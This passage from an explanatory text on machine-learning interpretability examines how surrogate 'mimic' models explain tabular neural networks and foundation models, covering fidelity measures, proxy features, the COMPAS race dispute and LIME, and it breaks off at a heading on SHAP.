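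The table gives the RMSE between each explanation and the network, so a lower value means a closer match. The units differ between data sets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Data set | Rows | Features | Additive mimic | Partial dependence | Averaged Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 17,000 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Loan risk scores from an online lender | 42,506 | 22 | 1.74 | 3.85 | 4.83 |
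| Magic (telescope signals) | 19,000 | 10 | 1.78 | 3.17 | 2.15 |
| Pneumonia risk | 14,199 | 46 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| FICO credit data | 9,861 | 24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The mimic was closest on all five, but this was largely to be expected, because all three methods produce a sum of curves and only the mimic is trained to minimize the squared gap. How far the other two fall behind is more informative. On the FICO data they are almost as close as the mimic, probably because many of the curves are nearly straight, as Tan and colleagues report. Partial dependence recovers the curves of a purely additive model exactly, so the methods should agree when a network is close to additive.

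Partial dependence and averaged Shapley values lose a lot of accuracy on the loan scores. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the same study, adds a simpler mimic that uses straight lines and only some of the features. This mimic predicted the true loan scores better than either set of curves, with an RMSE of 3.45, compared with 4.31 for partial dependence and 5.10 for averaged Shapley values. One possible reason is that the two curve methods run the network on artificial combinations of features, such as a huge loan to someone with almost no income, where its output may be erratic.

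Averaging across cases causes part of the Shapley values' error. When they were used one case at a time, their error on the true loan scores was 1.99, close to the network's 1.91. This is expected, though, because the Shapley values for a case add up to the network's prediction by definition.

The accuracy gap between the mimic and the network also varies by dataset. On the FICO and pneumonia data, the mimic's AUC (about 0.79 and 0.82) was within 0.001 of the network's. On Magic, the mimic's AUC was 0.91 and the network's was 0.94. On bike rentals, the mimic's error was 0.98, compared with 0.38 for the network and 0.60 for a tiny network with eight hidden neurons.

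These figures also show roughly how much of what the mimic left out was real signal. If all of it had been, the squared errors would add up, and the mimic's error on the loan scores would be √(1.91² + 1.74²), or about 2.58. The error was 2.35, so part of what the mimic failed to copy was probably the network's own mistakes. For bike rentals, the same calculation gives 1.00 and the actual error was 0.98, so nearly everything the mimic missed was real signal.

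### Whether the curves describe the network or the data

A mimic that predicts well might have learned about loans or pneumonia in general, but little that is specific to the network. To test this, Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 rows from an additive formula they had chosen. An additive model trained directly on this data had an RMSE of only 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the large network and 0.46 for the eight-neuron network. Additive models trained to mimic the two networks had errors of 0.12 and 0.46. They had copied the networks' mistakes, as an explanation of a network should.

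In another test, Tan and colleagues used the pneumonia data to train a network on blood oxygen and breathing rate, after sorting each into a few ranges, as doctors sometimes do. The mimic was trained only on the original measurements and the network's outputs, but its curves still had steps at the edges of those ranges.

FICO expected each of 16 features in its data to push the score in only one direction. The mimic's curves matched this expectation for 15 of them, but its score rose with the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account, when it should have fallen. To test the network itself, Tan and colleagues varied this feature in every row and found that the score rose with it for 70 per cent of applicants. This confirms the pattern on average, but a single curve cannot show that the other 30 per cent were different.

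Curves are harder to interpret when two features nearly duplicate each other. In the bike data, the later version doubled the rentals in every row with a temperature between 15 and 18 degrees, then retrained the network. The mimic's curve for temperature showed a bump, as expected, but so did its curve for "feels-like" temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. The second bump isn't necessarily a mistake, because the network itself may have learned to use both features.

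### What happens to interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An additive mimic cannot represent this. Training finds the sum of separate curves closest to the complex model, so each curve includes an average of the interaction and the rest is lost.

The loan network shows how this works. Take four applicants whose debt d and missed payments m are each 0 or 1. Unit 2 outputs 0 for all of them, and unit 1 outputs 1 only when d and m are both 1. Since the four are evenly balanced, the effect of debt in the best additive mimic is the difference between two averages. The network's average score is −1 for the two applicants with no debt and (−1 + 1) / 2 = 0 for the two with d = 1, so debt adds 1. By symmetry, missed payments also add 1. The overall average is −0.5, which gives

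mimic score = −1.5 + d + m

| d | m | Network's score | Mimic's score | Gap | Decision by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Refuse |

The two models agree on every decision. The squared gaps between their outputs add up to 1, and the squared distances of the network's outputs from their mean add up to 3, so R² is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

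In the mimic, debt alone raises the score by 1. In the network, raising d from 0 to 1 adds nothing for an applicant with no missed payments (m = 0) and adds 2 for one with missed payments (m = 1). The mimic's figure is the average of these two effects and isn't correct for any of the four applicants.

An interaction may also not show up in the curves. Tan and colleagues added several interactions to their formula, including the product x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any value of x₁, the product averages to zero over x₂, so the curve for x₁ looked the same as before. The only sign that something was missing from the mimic was the gap between it and the network, which rose from 0.08 to 0.35 after all the interactions were added.

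The developer can add terms for pairs of features to the mimic. For the four applicants, −1 + 2dm matches the network exactly. On the bike data, adding pairs reduced the mimic's error from 0.98 to 0.60. One important pair was the time of day and whether it was a working day, because demand peaks around commuting hours on working days and around midday at weekends. Pairs reduced the error on the loan scores from 2.35 to 2.13 and made almost no difference on the FICO and pneumonia data. But each pair needs a surface instead of a curve, and the 22 features in the loan data form 231 pairs.

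### Trees compared with curves

A decision tree can represent interactions without extra terms, because each question applies only to the cases that reach it. A tree with three leaves reproduces the four applicants' scores exactly. If d is 0, the score is −1. If d is 1, the score is −1 when m is 0 and 1 when m is 1.

Trees are worse at gradual or diagonal patterns because each split uses one feature. Over its full range, the loan network refuses applicants beyond a sloping line, which a tree has to approximate with steps. The best tree that splits once on m and then once on d splits m at 0.8. It refuses applicants with d over 0.3 if m is above that cut-off, and those with d over 1.1 if m is below it. If applicants are spread evenly over the range, the tree agrees with the network on about 91 per cent of them.

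Tan and colleagues trained both kinds of mimic on the same networks. These figures measure accuracy against true outcomes, not fidelity:

| Data set | Measure | Network | Additive mimic | Additive mimic with pairs | Tree mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loan risk scores | RMSE (lower is better) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Magic | AUC (higher is better) | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.914 |
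| Pneumonia risk | AUC (higher is better) | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| FICO credit data | AUC (higher is better) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.782 |

The tree did better than the plain additive mimic on the bike rental and Magic data, where interactions seem to matter, and worse on the medical and credit data. The Magic result is odd because adding pairwise interactions to the additive mimic made no difference, even though the tree, which can use interactions, did better.

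The tree's score on bike rentals also flatters trees as explanations. The smallest tree that matched the additive mimic's fidelity had 64 leaves and was hard to read even on a screen. That tree had an error of 1.0, so the one that reached 0.60 was presumably much larger. The largest tree that fitted legibly on a page was four levels deep and had an error of 1.16. (In the team's user study, people also ranked features more accurately from curves than from this tree.)

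### Trees with a formula in each leaf

A model-based tree splits the data into groups as an ordinary tree does, but each leaf contains a small model, such as a linear formula, instead of a single number. Ideally, the splits account for interactions between features, so that within each group every feature has a simple effect that doesn't depend on the others.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four algorithms for growing model-based trees, called SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. They simulated data from known formulas, trained target models on it, and fitted the trees to the target models' predictions. They repeated this 100 times, using 1,000 rows for training and 500 for testing.

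In one formula, y = x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, the effect of x₂ changes gradually with x₃. This interaction accounts for 15 per cent of the variation, so a single linear formula could reach an R² of only about 0.85. When SLIM mimicked a set of boosted trees, it reached an R² of 0.963 on test rows with about two leaves and 0.991 with about 14. Most of the improvement came from the first split. The other dozen leaves added less than 0.03 and made the tree much harder to read.

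Another formula had a different linear pattern in each of four groups. With one common setting, SLIM and GUIDE used exactly four leaves in every run. MOB and CTree tended to split on the wrong feature, so they needed many more leaves and still had lower fidelity.

SLIM's trees for the first formula were unstable at one intermediate setting, with anywhere from 2 to 14 leaves depending on the random sample. A bank that used a different sample of its customers could therefore get a very different explanation of the same kind of model. Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM or GUIDE when distinct subgroups are likely, and MOB or CTree when interactions are gradual, though they think an additive model with pairwise interactions may be better for gradual ones. Their formulas had only three or four features, and they specified which interactions the target models should include, so real data would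 probably be harder.

### Choosing a fidelity measure

The rows used for testing can matter as much as the measure. The mimic of the four applicants agreed with the network on every decision but had an R² of only 2/3. Suppose the developer refits it to applicants spread evenly over the whole range, with d and m anywhere from 0 to 2, and allows the curves to bend:

| Applicants | Same decision | R² | Effect of raising d from 0 to 1, according to the mimic | The same change in the network when m = 0 |
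|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four with d and m of 0 or 1 | 100% | 0.67 | +1 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 96% | 0.98 | +1.5 | 0 |

R² rises to a level most people would consider excellent, but agreement on decisions falls, and the mimic's account of debt becomes less accurate for applicants with no missed payments. Over the wider range, the interaction makes up only about 2 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, so it has little effect on R².

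RMSE has the opposite weakness, because a few extreme rows can dominate it. Tan and colleagues also tried building curves from the network's gradients. For the small network trained on Magic, these curves had an RMSE of 35.4, compared with 1.12 for the additive mimic. Sixteen enormous gradients caused the high error, though 99 per cent of the gradients were of ordinary size. AUC was much less affected, at 0.85, because it depends only on how cases are ranked.

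A suitable measure therefore depends on what the lender wants from the mimic. If the aim is to predict who will be refused, the lender can measure how often the two models make the same decision, particularly for applicants near the cut-off. If the score also sets the interest rate, RMSE is more informative because it reflects the size of the gap between the models' scores. Testing a claim about what a feature does still requires changing that feature in both models' inputs. For example, raising d from 0 to 1 for the applicant at (0, 0) increases the four-applicant mimic's score by 1 but leaves the network's at −1.

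### Distilling tabular foundation models

Most recent work on distilling tabular foundation models aims to make predictions faster. TabPFN needs far more computing per prediction than a small model does. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a proprietary tool from Prior Labs, TabPFN's developer, that takes a training table and produces either a small neural network or a tree ensemble. The resulting model works only for that table and scores one row at a time. The next version has the same tool, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the distilled models take less than a millisecond per prediction on an ordinary processor and keep most of TabPFN's predictive performance. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) also distils tabular foundation models into gradient-boosted trees.

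The evidence for how well this works is thin. In the 2025 report, Prior Labs says the distilled models still outperformed tuned tree-based models on its own collection of data sets with fewer than 10,000 rows. The comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how closely the distilled models match TabPFN.

Prior Labs also suggests that distilled models suit companies whose regulatory or interpretability requirements prevent them from changing model types. Distillation may help a bank whose approval process already covers tree ensembles, but it doesn't make the model readable. Prior Labs says its tool could easily support other types of model, and an additive model or a small tree would be the obvious choice for interpretation.

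To learn how TabPFN treats new applicants, a developer who tried this should score rows other than the labelled ones it works from. TabPFN already has the outcomes for those labelled rows, so its scores for them may largely repeat those outcomes.

Some methods called distillation are not mimicry in this sense. *TabDistill* (2025), designed for tables with very few labelled rows, passes the table through a large pretrained model and uses that model's internal values to produce a small neural network. One version uses TabPFN. Another uses the language model T0pp, and first turns each row into sentences that state the value in each column. In the T0pp version, the small network then trains for another 100 passes over the labelled rows. This fits it to the true outcomes, so it may become more accurate but match the large model less closely.

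## Why can a mimic that predicts well still miss the mechanism?

A mimic model can predict well and still miss the mechanism because it is trained only to match the target model's outputs, so any computation that gives nearly the same scores on the training rows is good enough. The mimic can miss the mechanism in four ways. Two features may be so closely correlated that the mimic can use either. The mimic may be too simple to represent what the target model does. The two models may agree only on the kinds of rows that the developer sampled. Finally, models with the same outputs can compute them differently.

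### Features that stand in for one another

Suppose the lender numbers its districts from 0 to 2, and the district code r, which the loan network never receives, happens to equal missed payments m in every record. A developer who trains a mimic on debt d and r could then end up with

mimic score = −1 + 2 × max(0, d + r − 1) − max(0, r − 1)

This is the network's own formula with r in place of m, so it matches every score exactly. Testing it on rows held back from training doesn't help, because r equals m in those rows too. The difference appears only when someone changes one feature and leaves the other alone:

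| Applicant | Network's score | Mimic's score |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1, m = 0, r = 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Same applicant with r raised to 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Same applicant with m raised to 1 | 1 | −1 |

The mimic would refuse this applicant if she lived in a different district, even though district has no effect on the network's decision. It would also approve her no matter how many payments she had missed.

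Many other mimics fit the records just as well. We can replace r in the formula with w × r + (1 − w) × m, where w is any number from 0 to 1. Because r equals m in every record, the scores there are the same for every w. But raising r from 0 to 1 for the applicant above adds 2w to her score, which could be anything from 0 to 2. The records contain no information about w, so its value depends on incidental details of the training algorithm, such as which column it tries first.

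The lender can avoid the problem here by giving the mimic only the columns the network receives. That wouldn't be enough if the network received both r and m but used only m. And outsiders often don't have the target model's inputs at all.

### Rudin's argument about faithfulness

Rudin objects that a mimic that agrees with the complex model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent. Because nobody can tell which explanations are wrong, she concludes that people can't trust any of them, and therefore can't trust the complex model either.

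The last step doesn't follow, because an unreliable explanation is a reason to ignore the explanation, not necessarily the model. A hospital might still have good evidence from a trial that the model's predictions are accurate. Rudin also grants that a mimic with 90 per cent agreement explains the target most of the time, but a mimic can agree with a decision without explaining it. The mimic that uses r agrees with the loan network on every record, yet it gives the wrong reason whenever missed payments made the difference.

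For the same reason, Rudin's claim that a perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary is true only if the two models match on every possible input. If they match only on the existing records, a lender that switched to the mimic would start refusing people because of where they live as soon as r and m no longer coincided.

Her other argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on imperfect fidelity. A mimic that performs almost identically to the target might use completely different features, as in her example of the rearrest model and the mimic that uses race. She suggests calling the output of such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Calling the loan mimic's output a trend would help, since the lender does refuse more people in districts with a high r, but not because of r.

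Rudin's preference for interpretable models also rests on a claim about their accuracy, but her argument about faithfulness stands or falls without it.

### The dispute over COMPAS and race

Rudin's main real example is a 2016 investigation of the COMPAS risk score by the news organisation ProPublica. Reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The resulting article, *Machine Bias*, reported that the score was biased against black defendants. Its evidence included a statistical test that "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later offending, age and gender. According to the same article, COMPAS draws on 137 questions, none of which asks about race.

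The test was a logistic regression, which ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out in full. It predicted whether COMPAS had rated each of 6,172 defendants as medium or high risk instead of low, so it was in effect a mimic of COMPAS, built from features that reporters could find in public records. Being black added 0.477 to the log-odds of a higher rating. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faced a felony charge and didn't reoffend within two years, the predicted chance of a higher rating is 18 per cent if he is white and 26 per cent if he is black. The article's figure of "45 percent more likely" comes from this comparison. With five prior offences, the chances would be 45 and 57 per cent, a relative increase of only 26 per cent.

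Rudin thinks ProPublica built an explanation model that depended on race and wrongly concluded that COMPAS did too. The evidence comes from Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), who tried to reconstruct part of the score in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. A guide from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, gives a formula in which age has a fixed negative weight. If the formula were right, the lowest scores at each age would fall on a straight line. Instead, the line bent, with the general risk score falling by 0.056 points per year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

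They subtracted this curve from the scores and trained four types of model to predict what remained, with and without race as a feature. These were the errors for the general risk score:

| Type of model | RMSE without race | RMSE with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

Rudin and colleagues conclude that for every model that used race, there was an almost equally accurate one that didn't, so an accurate model that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS does. They suggest that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

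The logic is sound, but race may matter more than this suggests. Adding race reduced the error of all four models. About half of ProPublica's sample was black, so the linear model's improvement corresponds to a gap of at least 0.2 points between black defendants and others with similar records. For someone under 33, being four years younger has roughly the same effect. The gap doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because the score also depends on answers about work, education and drug use, which neither team had. If those answers are correlated with race, race can stand in for them, just as r stands in for m.

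Rudin and colleagues also fault ProPublica for assuming that the score changes linearly with age, but the regression ProPublica published sorts defendants into three age bands. Bands still have a similar weakness. On the reconstructed curve, the score drops by about 0.8 points between ages 25 and 45, which the regression treats as one band. If the black defendants in that band were younger on average than the others, the regression would attribute part of the effect of age to race.

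Northpointe raised a similar objection to the reconstruction. The researchers had compared models with and without age to check that age had no further effect after they subtracted the curve, but they left age at first arrest in both models. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) replied that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none. They also pointed out that Northpointe now called its published formula informal and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Those statements by Northpointe make it more likely that the researchers were right about the bend.

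ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression as answering a different question, which was whether black defendants were more likely to get a high score than others of similar age, gender and criminal history. They were, and this holds as a trend even if COMPAS ignores race. ProPublica also had evidence that didn't involve a mimic. Among people not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23 per cent of white defendants. This matters to a defendant regardless of the mechanism. The law professor Danielle Citron told ProPublica that the point of due process is to prevent false accusations.

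*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica's article, concludes that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so unequal error rates can't reveal which features a score uses either.

ProPublica had good evidence of a disparity, but its regression could not support the claim that it had "isolated the effect of race". Race isn't on the questionnaire, so the open question about the mechanism is how much weight COMPAS gives to answers correlated with race. An agency could investigate this by changing those answers and recalculating the score. Agencies that use COMPAS have full access to its logic, according to Northpointe, but defendants do not.

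Without that access, researchers can still consider more than one mimic. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) takes a broad class of models that predict COMPAS scores fairly well and calculates the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex among them. For the loan mimics, reliance on r would range from none to total. For COMPAS, the study concludes that race, sex and unmeasured features correlated with them are probably not the dominant factors, although they could be minor ones. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one good model in the class relies on them as much as COMPAS does.

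*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) applies a similar idea to 7,214 Broward County defendants and finds good models that don't rely on race. These models predict rearrest, not the COMPAS score, so they show that race isn't needed to predict rearrest but don't show how COMPAS works.

### When the mimic is too simple

An additive mimic can't represent the loan network's interaction between debt and missed payments, however much data it has. Low fidelity sometimes reveals this kind of limitation. Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve y = x × sin(x), with a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network reached an R² of 0.98 against the true values, but a linear mimic's fidelity was −0.01, slightly worse than predicting the same number everywhere. The curve is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat.

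A missed mechanism is harder to notice when the mimic leaves only a small part of the variation unexplained. The additive mimic, for example, had an R² of 0.98 but was wrong about debt for people with no missed payments.

The part of the model that the mimic misses may also be what made the complex model worth using. Eshbaugh wanted to show this with medical insurance data, where a linear mimic matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but predicted actual costs worse than ordinary linear regression. Those exact figures are doubtful, but a mimic can lose some predictive accuracy even in an ideal case. If the network had learned the true average cost for every combination of features, its errors would be pure noise. The best linear copy of the network would then be the same formula as the best linear model of the costs, because the noise is unrelated to the features. The network accounts for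 87 per cent of the variation in costs and the mimic for 92 per cent of the variation in the network's output, so the mimic would account for 0.92 × 0.87, or 80 per cent, of the variation in costs.

Linear regression gets 78 per cent in Eshbaugh's experiment, which is nearly the same. All of the network's advantage would be in the 8 per cent the mimic leaves out. An insurer that wanted to know why the network beats its old linear formula would learn nothing from a linear mimic, even with a fidelity of 0.92.

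A simple check is to train another model of the same type as the mimic directly on the true outcomes. If the mimic is no more accurate than that model, it probably hasn't captured what makes the network better.

### Agreement that ends where the data end

Suppose the lender built its mimic in good years, when no applicant had m above 1. Unit 2 of the network, max(0, m − 1), was always 0, so the mimic's formula, −1 + 2 × max(0, d + m − 1), matched every score. In a recession, an applicant arrives with d = 0 and m = 1.9. The mimic scores her 0.8, which is a refusal, but the network scores her −0.1 and approves the loan.

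The mimic was right for the applicants used to build and test it, but its fidelity there was no evidence that it would match the model for other kinds of applicants.

Eshbaugh tested this on California house prices. The models were trained only on the middle 80 per cent of homes by income, then tested on the lowest and highest 10 per cent as well. The mimic was linear, and the errors are against true prices:

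| Homes by income | Fidelity (R²) | Network's RMSE | Mimic's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity dropped sharply for the poorest homes. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network's highly nonlinear behavior on those homes. The way R² is calculated may also contribute. R² compares the gap between the mimic and the network with the spread of the network's outputs, so if the network predicts similar prices for most poor homes, R² can fall even if the gap stays the same size.

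The result for the richest homes is more worrying. Fidelity was about the same as in the middle group, but the network's error rose by almost 80 per cent, and the mimic became more accurate than the network. Someone monitoring only fidelity would not have noticed the change. However, this test used one data set and a mimic that never matched the network very closely, so it doesn't show how often a good mimic fails on unfamiliar cases.

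Interventions have a related problem. To separate r from m, a tester has to create an applicant unlike any in the records, and a complex model may behave erratically on such a row. If r and m always vary together in practice, the difference doesn't matter for predicting the next decision, but it does once an applicant moves house, the lender redraws its districts, or a regulator asks whether the model uses location.

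### Different computations with similar results

Even a mimic that matches on every possible input may not work the same way inside. The loan network's score can also be written as

score = −m + 2 × max(0, d + m − 1) − max(0, 1 − m)

This gives the same score as the original for every applicant, so no query can distinguish the two networks. For d = 0.5 and m = 1.5, the score is −1.5 + 2 − 0 = 0.5, as before. But the last unit is now active when m is below 1, whereas the original unit 2 is active when m is above 1. This difference matters to an engineer who wants to remove or edit a unit, but not to an applicant, since every change to her application has the same effect in both networks.

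Biloš and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in three tabular foundation models: TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra. The models' average accuracies on 49 classification data sets were 0.854, 0.864 and 0.860, respectively. Similar accuracy is a weaker match than identical outputs, because two models that are each right about 86 per cent of the time could still disagree on up to 28 per cent of cases.

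The models form their answers at different depths. In most of TabPFNv2's 12 layers, a linear probe predicted the class of a new row little better than chance. Its accuracy then jumped from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9. In TabICLv2, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier reached 0.824 after only the first of the 12 main blocks.

The researchers then looked for a simple rule, which they call a readout, that could turn each model's internal values into its predictions. For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the best rule was a weighted vote, which adds up the attention weights that a late layer assigns to the labelled rows in each class. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the internal values of all the labelled rows in a class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new row. In a loan decision, the weighted vote would compare an applicant with a few particular past borrowers, while TabICLv2's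 rule would compare her with the average borrower who defaulted and the average borrower who repaid.

They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it passes four tests:

- Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
- It chooses the same classes as the model, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.8.
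- It still works after an intervention that keeps only the parts of the model named in the rule.

Of the four tests, only the intervention does more than compare outputs. The vote passed all four on 40 of the 49 data sets for TabPFNv2, and the class averages passed all four on 43 for TabICLv2.

When the researchers made layer 9 of TabPFNv2 pay equal attention to every labelled row, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always choosing the most common class. This is strong evidence that the model needs the vote, but it doesn't show that the vote is sufficient. The criterion requires keeping only the part named in the rule, and this test disabled that part instead. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may contribute when there are many classes. The correlation between the vote and the model's probabilities fell from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten.

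Counting 40 passes also obscures some large failures. On average, the vote was 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2. It trailed by at most 3 points on each of the 40 data sets that passed, so it must have trailed by an average of at least about 14 points on the other nine. The researchers say the vote isn't fully faithful to Mitra because it trails by 4.5 points on average. By the same standard, it isn't fully faithful to TabPFNv2 either.

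Next, they applied each rule to the other models' internal values:

| Model | Its own accuracy | With the weighted vote | With class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 |

TabPFNv2 lost 33 points with class averages, and TabICLv2 lost almost 40 with the vote. The two models clearly arrange their internal information differently, despite their similar accuracy. Mitra is less clear-cut, since it lost only 9 points with class averages.

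A rule that fits well isn't necessarily the one a model uses. When Biloš and colleagues had the five nearest labelled rows vote on the class in TabICLv2, accuracy was 0.856, slightly better than with class averages. They state that their rules "are not claims about internal computation" and only describe how inputs relate to outputs. This caution is justified, but it is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which presents the rules as mechanisms confirmed by causal intervention.

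The models also respond differently to changes that shouldn't matter. Reordering a table's columns could change accuracy by up to 8 points in models without built-in protection, but it had almost no effect on Mitra. A mimic trained on a table with its columns in one fixed order would not reveal this difference.

### Measuring more than predictions

*Surrogate Fidelity* separates agreement between language models into levels. Its figures come from eleven models answering yes-or-no reading questions, and each is the median r² (squared correlation) across pairs of models:

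| Level | What is compared | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How strongly each model favours yes over no | 0.718 |
| Attribution | How much that preference changes when a sentence is removed | 0.451 |
| Mechanism: attention | How much attention each sentence gets | 0.904 |
| Mechanism: direction | Whether removing a sentence pushes the internal values towards yes or no | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention against the other's attributions | 0.002 |

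The two mechanism rows cover only the five models whose internal values the researchers could examine. Attention patterns were very similar across these models, but the researchers could learn almost nothing from them about which sentences affected another model's answer. Looking inside a model may therefore not teach us about its mechanism if the measurement has little to do with the output.

Much of the agreement on predictions was agreement on the right answer, so the gap between prediction and attribution needs careful interpretation. Among questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, with yes and no questions taken separately, agreement on predictions fell to about 0.2 and agreement on attributions rose above 0.5. Similarly, if a loan mimic refuses the same people as the target model, the two models' scores will be highly correlated overall, even if they rank the refused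 applicants quite differently. The lender can check for this by measuring fidelity separately among approved and refused applicants.

These models were trained independently, not to mimic each other. But a lender could test a mimic at the attribution level using only queries, by changing one feature at a time in both models and comparing the changes in score. The mimic that uses r would match the original model's predictions perfectly but fail this test when the lender changed r.

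### Can a false model still give understanding?

Philosophers of science, including Will Fleisher and Emily Sullivan, have answered objections like Rudin's by arguing that a false model can still help people understand something. Scientists often use idealisations, or deliberate simplifications. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No real gas is like this, but the law explains well why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. On this view, a mimic's differences from its target aren't enough reason to reject it.

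The reply rebuts the claim that a mimic is useless unless its fidelity is perfect, but it is weaker against the claim that a mimic may use the wrong features. A physicist knows what the gas law leaves out and roughly when that starts to matter, such as at high pressure. A lender who knows that an additive mimic of the loan network leaves out interactions can use it in the same way. They can rely on it to learn that debt counts against applicants on average, but not to advise someone with no missed payments to pay off a debt.

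The mimic that uses r isn't an idealisation in this sense, because it has as many terms as the network and so simplifies nothing. It replaces a feature that affects the decision with one that doesn't, and it wrongly predicts what would happen if something about an applicant were different, which is what she is most likely to ask. High fidelity isn't enough to tell this mimic from a useful idealisation, but we can do so by changing one feature at a time.

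The rules that Biloš and colleagues found are a good test of the reply, because the researchers defend them as useful descriptions that predict where each model will fail. A model that relies on a vote should suffer if someone flips the labels of the most central rows in the table. A model that relies on distances to class averages should suffer if someone replaces every value with its rank in the column, which keeps the order but distorts the distances. The team tried both on 24 data sets:

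| Attack | TabPFNv2 (vote) | TabICLv2 (class averages) | Mitra (vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of central rows | −3.7 points | −3.3 points | −2.8 points |
| Replace values with ranks | −8.0 points | −10.1 points | −0.4 points |

Biloš and colleagues point out that both attacks hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than they hurt an ordinary neural network trained on the same altered data, and take this as support for the rules. But the rules don't predict which model is vulnerable to which attack. Flipping labels hurt the model that uses class averages more than it hurt Mitra, which uses a vote, and almost as much as it hurt TabPFNv2. Replacing values with ranks badly hurt one voting model but had no effect on the other, Mitra. The researchers attribute this to a step that converts Mitra's inputs to quantiles before the network processes them, which isn't part of the rule.

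## What does an explanation of a single prediction tell, and how far can it be trusted?

An explanation of a single prediction describes either how the model's score would respond to changes near one case, or how that score differs from the scores of a reference group. These are different quantities, so two correct explanations of the same decision can disagree. Each also depends on settings that the reader rarely sees, such as the size of the neighbourhood around the case or the people in the reference group. The numbers are hard to interpret without those settings, and even with them are often a poor guide to what would happen if an applicant changed something.

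### LIME: fitting a line around one case

An additive mimic of the loan network gets the effect of debt wrong because it averages over applicants for whom that effect differs. LIME avoids this by fitting a separate mimic to altered copies of each case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to give more weight to the copies closest to the original. LIME picks the simple model that minimises

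Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the target model, g is the simple model, and the sum runs over the altered copies z. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by limiting how many features the explanation can use. Each copy has weight π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 0.4, a copy at distance 0.1 gets a weight of 0.94 and one at distance 0.8 gets 0.02.

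Take a loan applicant with d = 0.8 and m = 0.4. Her score is −0.6, so the lender approves the loan. To see the effect of debt alone, hold m fixed, try one value of d on each side of hers, and fit a line to the three scores:

| Step either side | Values of d | Network's scores | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 | −1, −0.6, 0.2 | 1.5 |
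| 0.8 | 0, 0.8, 1.6 | −1, −0.6, 1 | 1.25 |

For this applicant, the network's score is flat until d reaches 0.6 and then rises by 2 per unit. A slope of 2 is exactly right for small changes. The other slopes average the flat and rising parts, which is reasonable for someone considering a large change. But the widest line is a bad guide to the decision. If all three points have equal weight, the line crosses zero at d = 0.96, whereas the network refuses this applicant only when d is above 1.1.

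Ribeiro and his co-authors accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the model's predictions for the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

### SHAP: dividing up a difference

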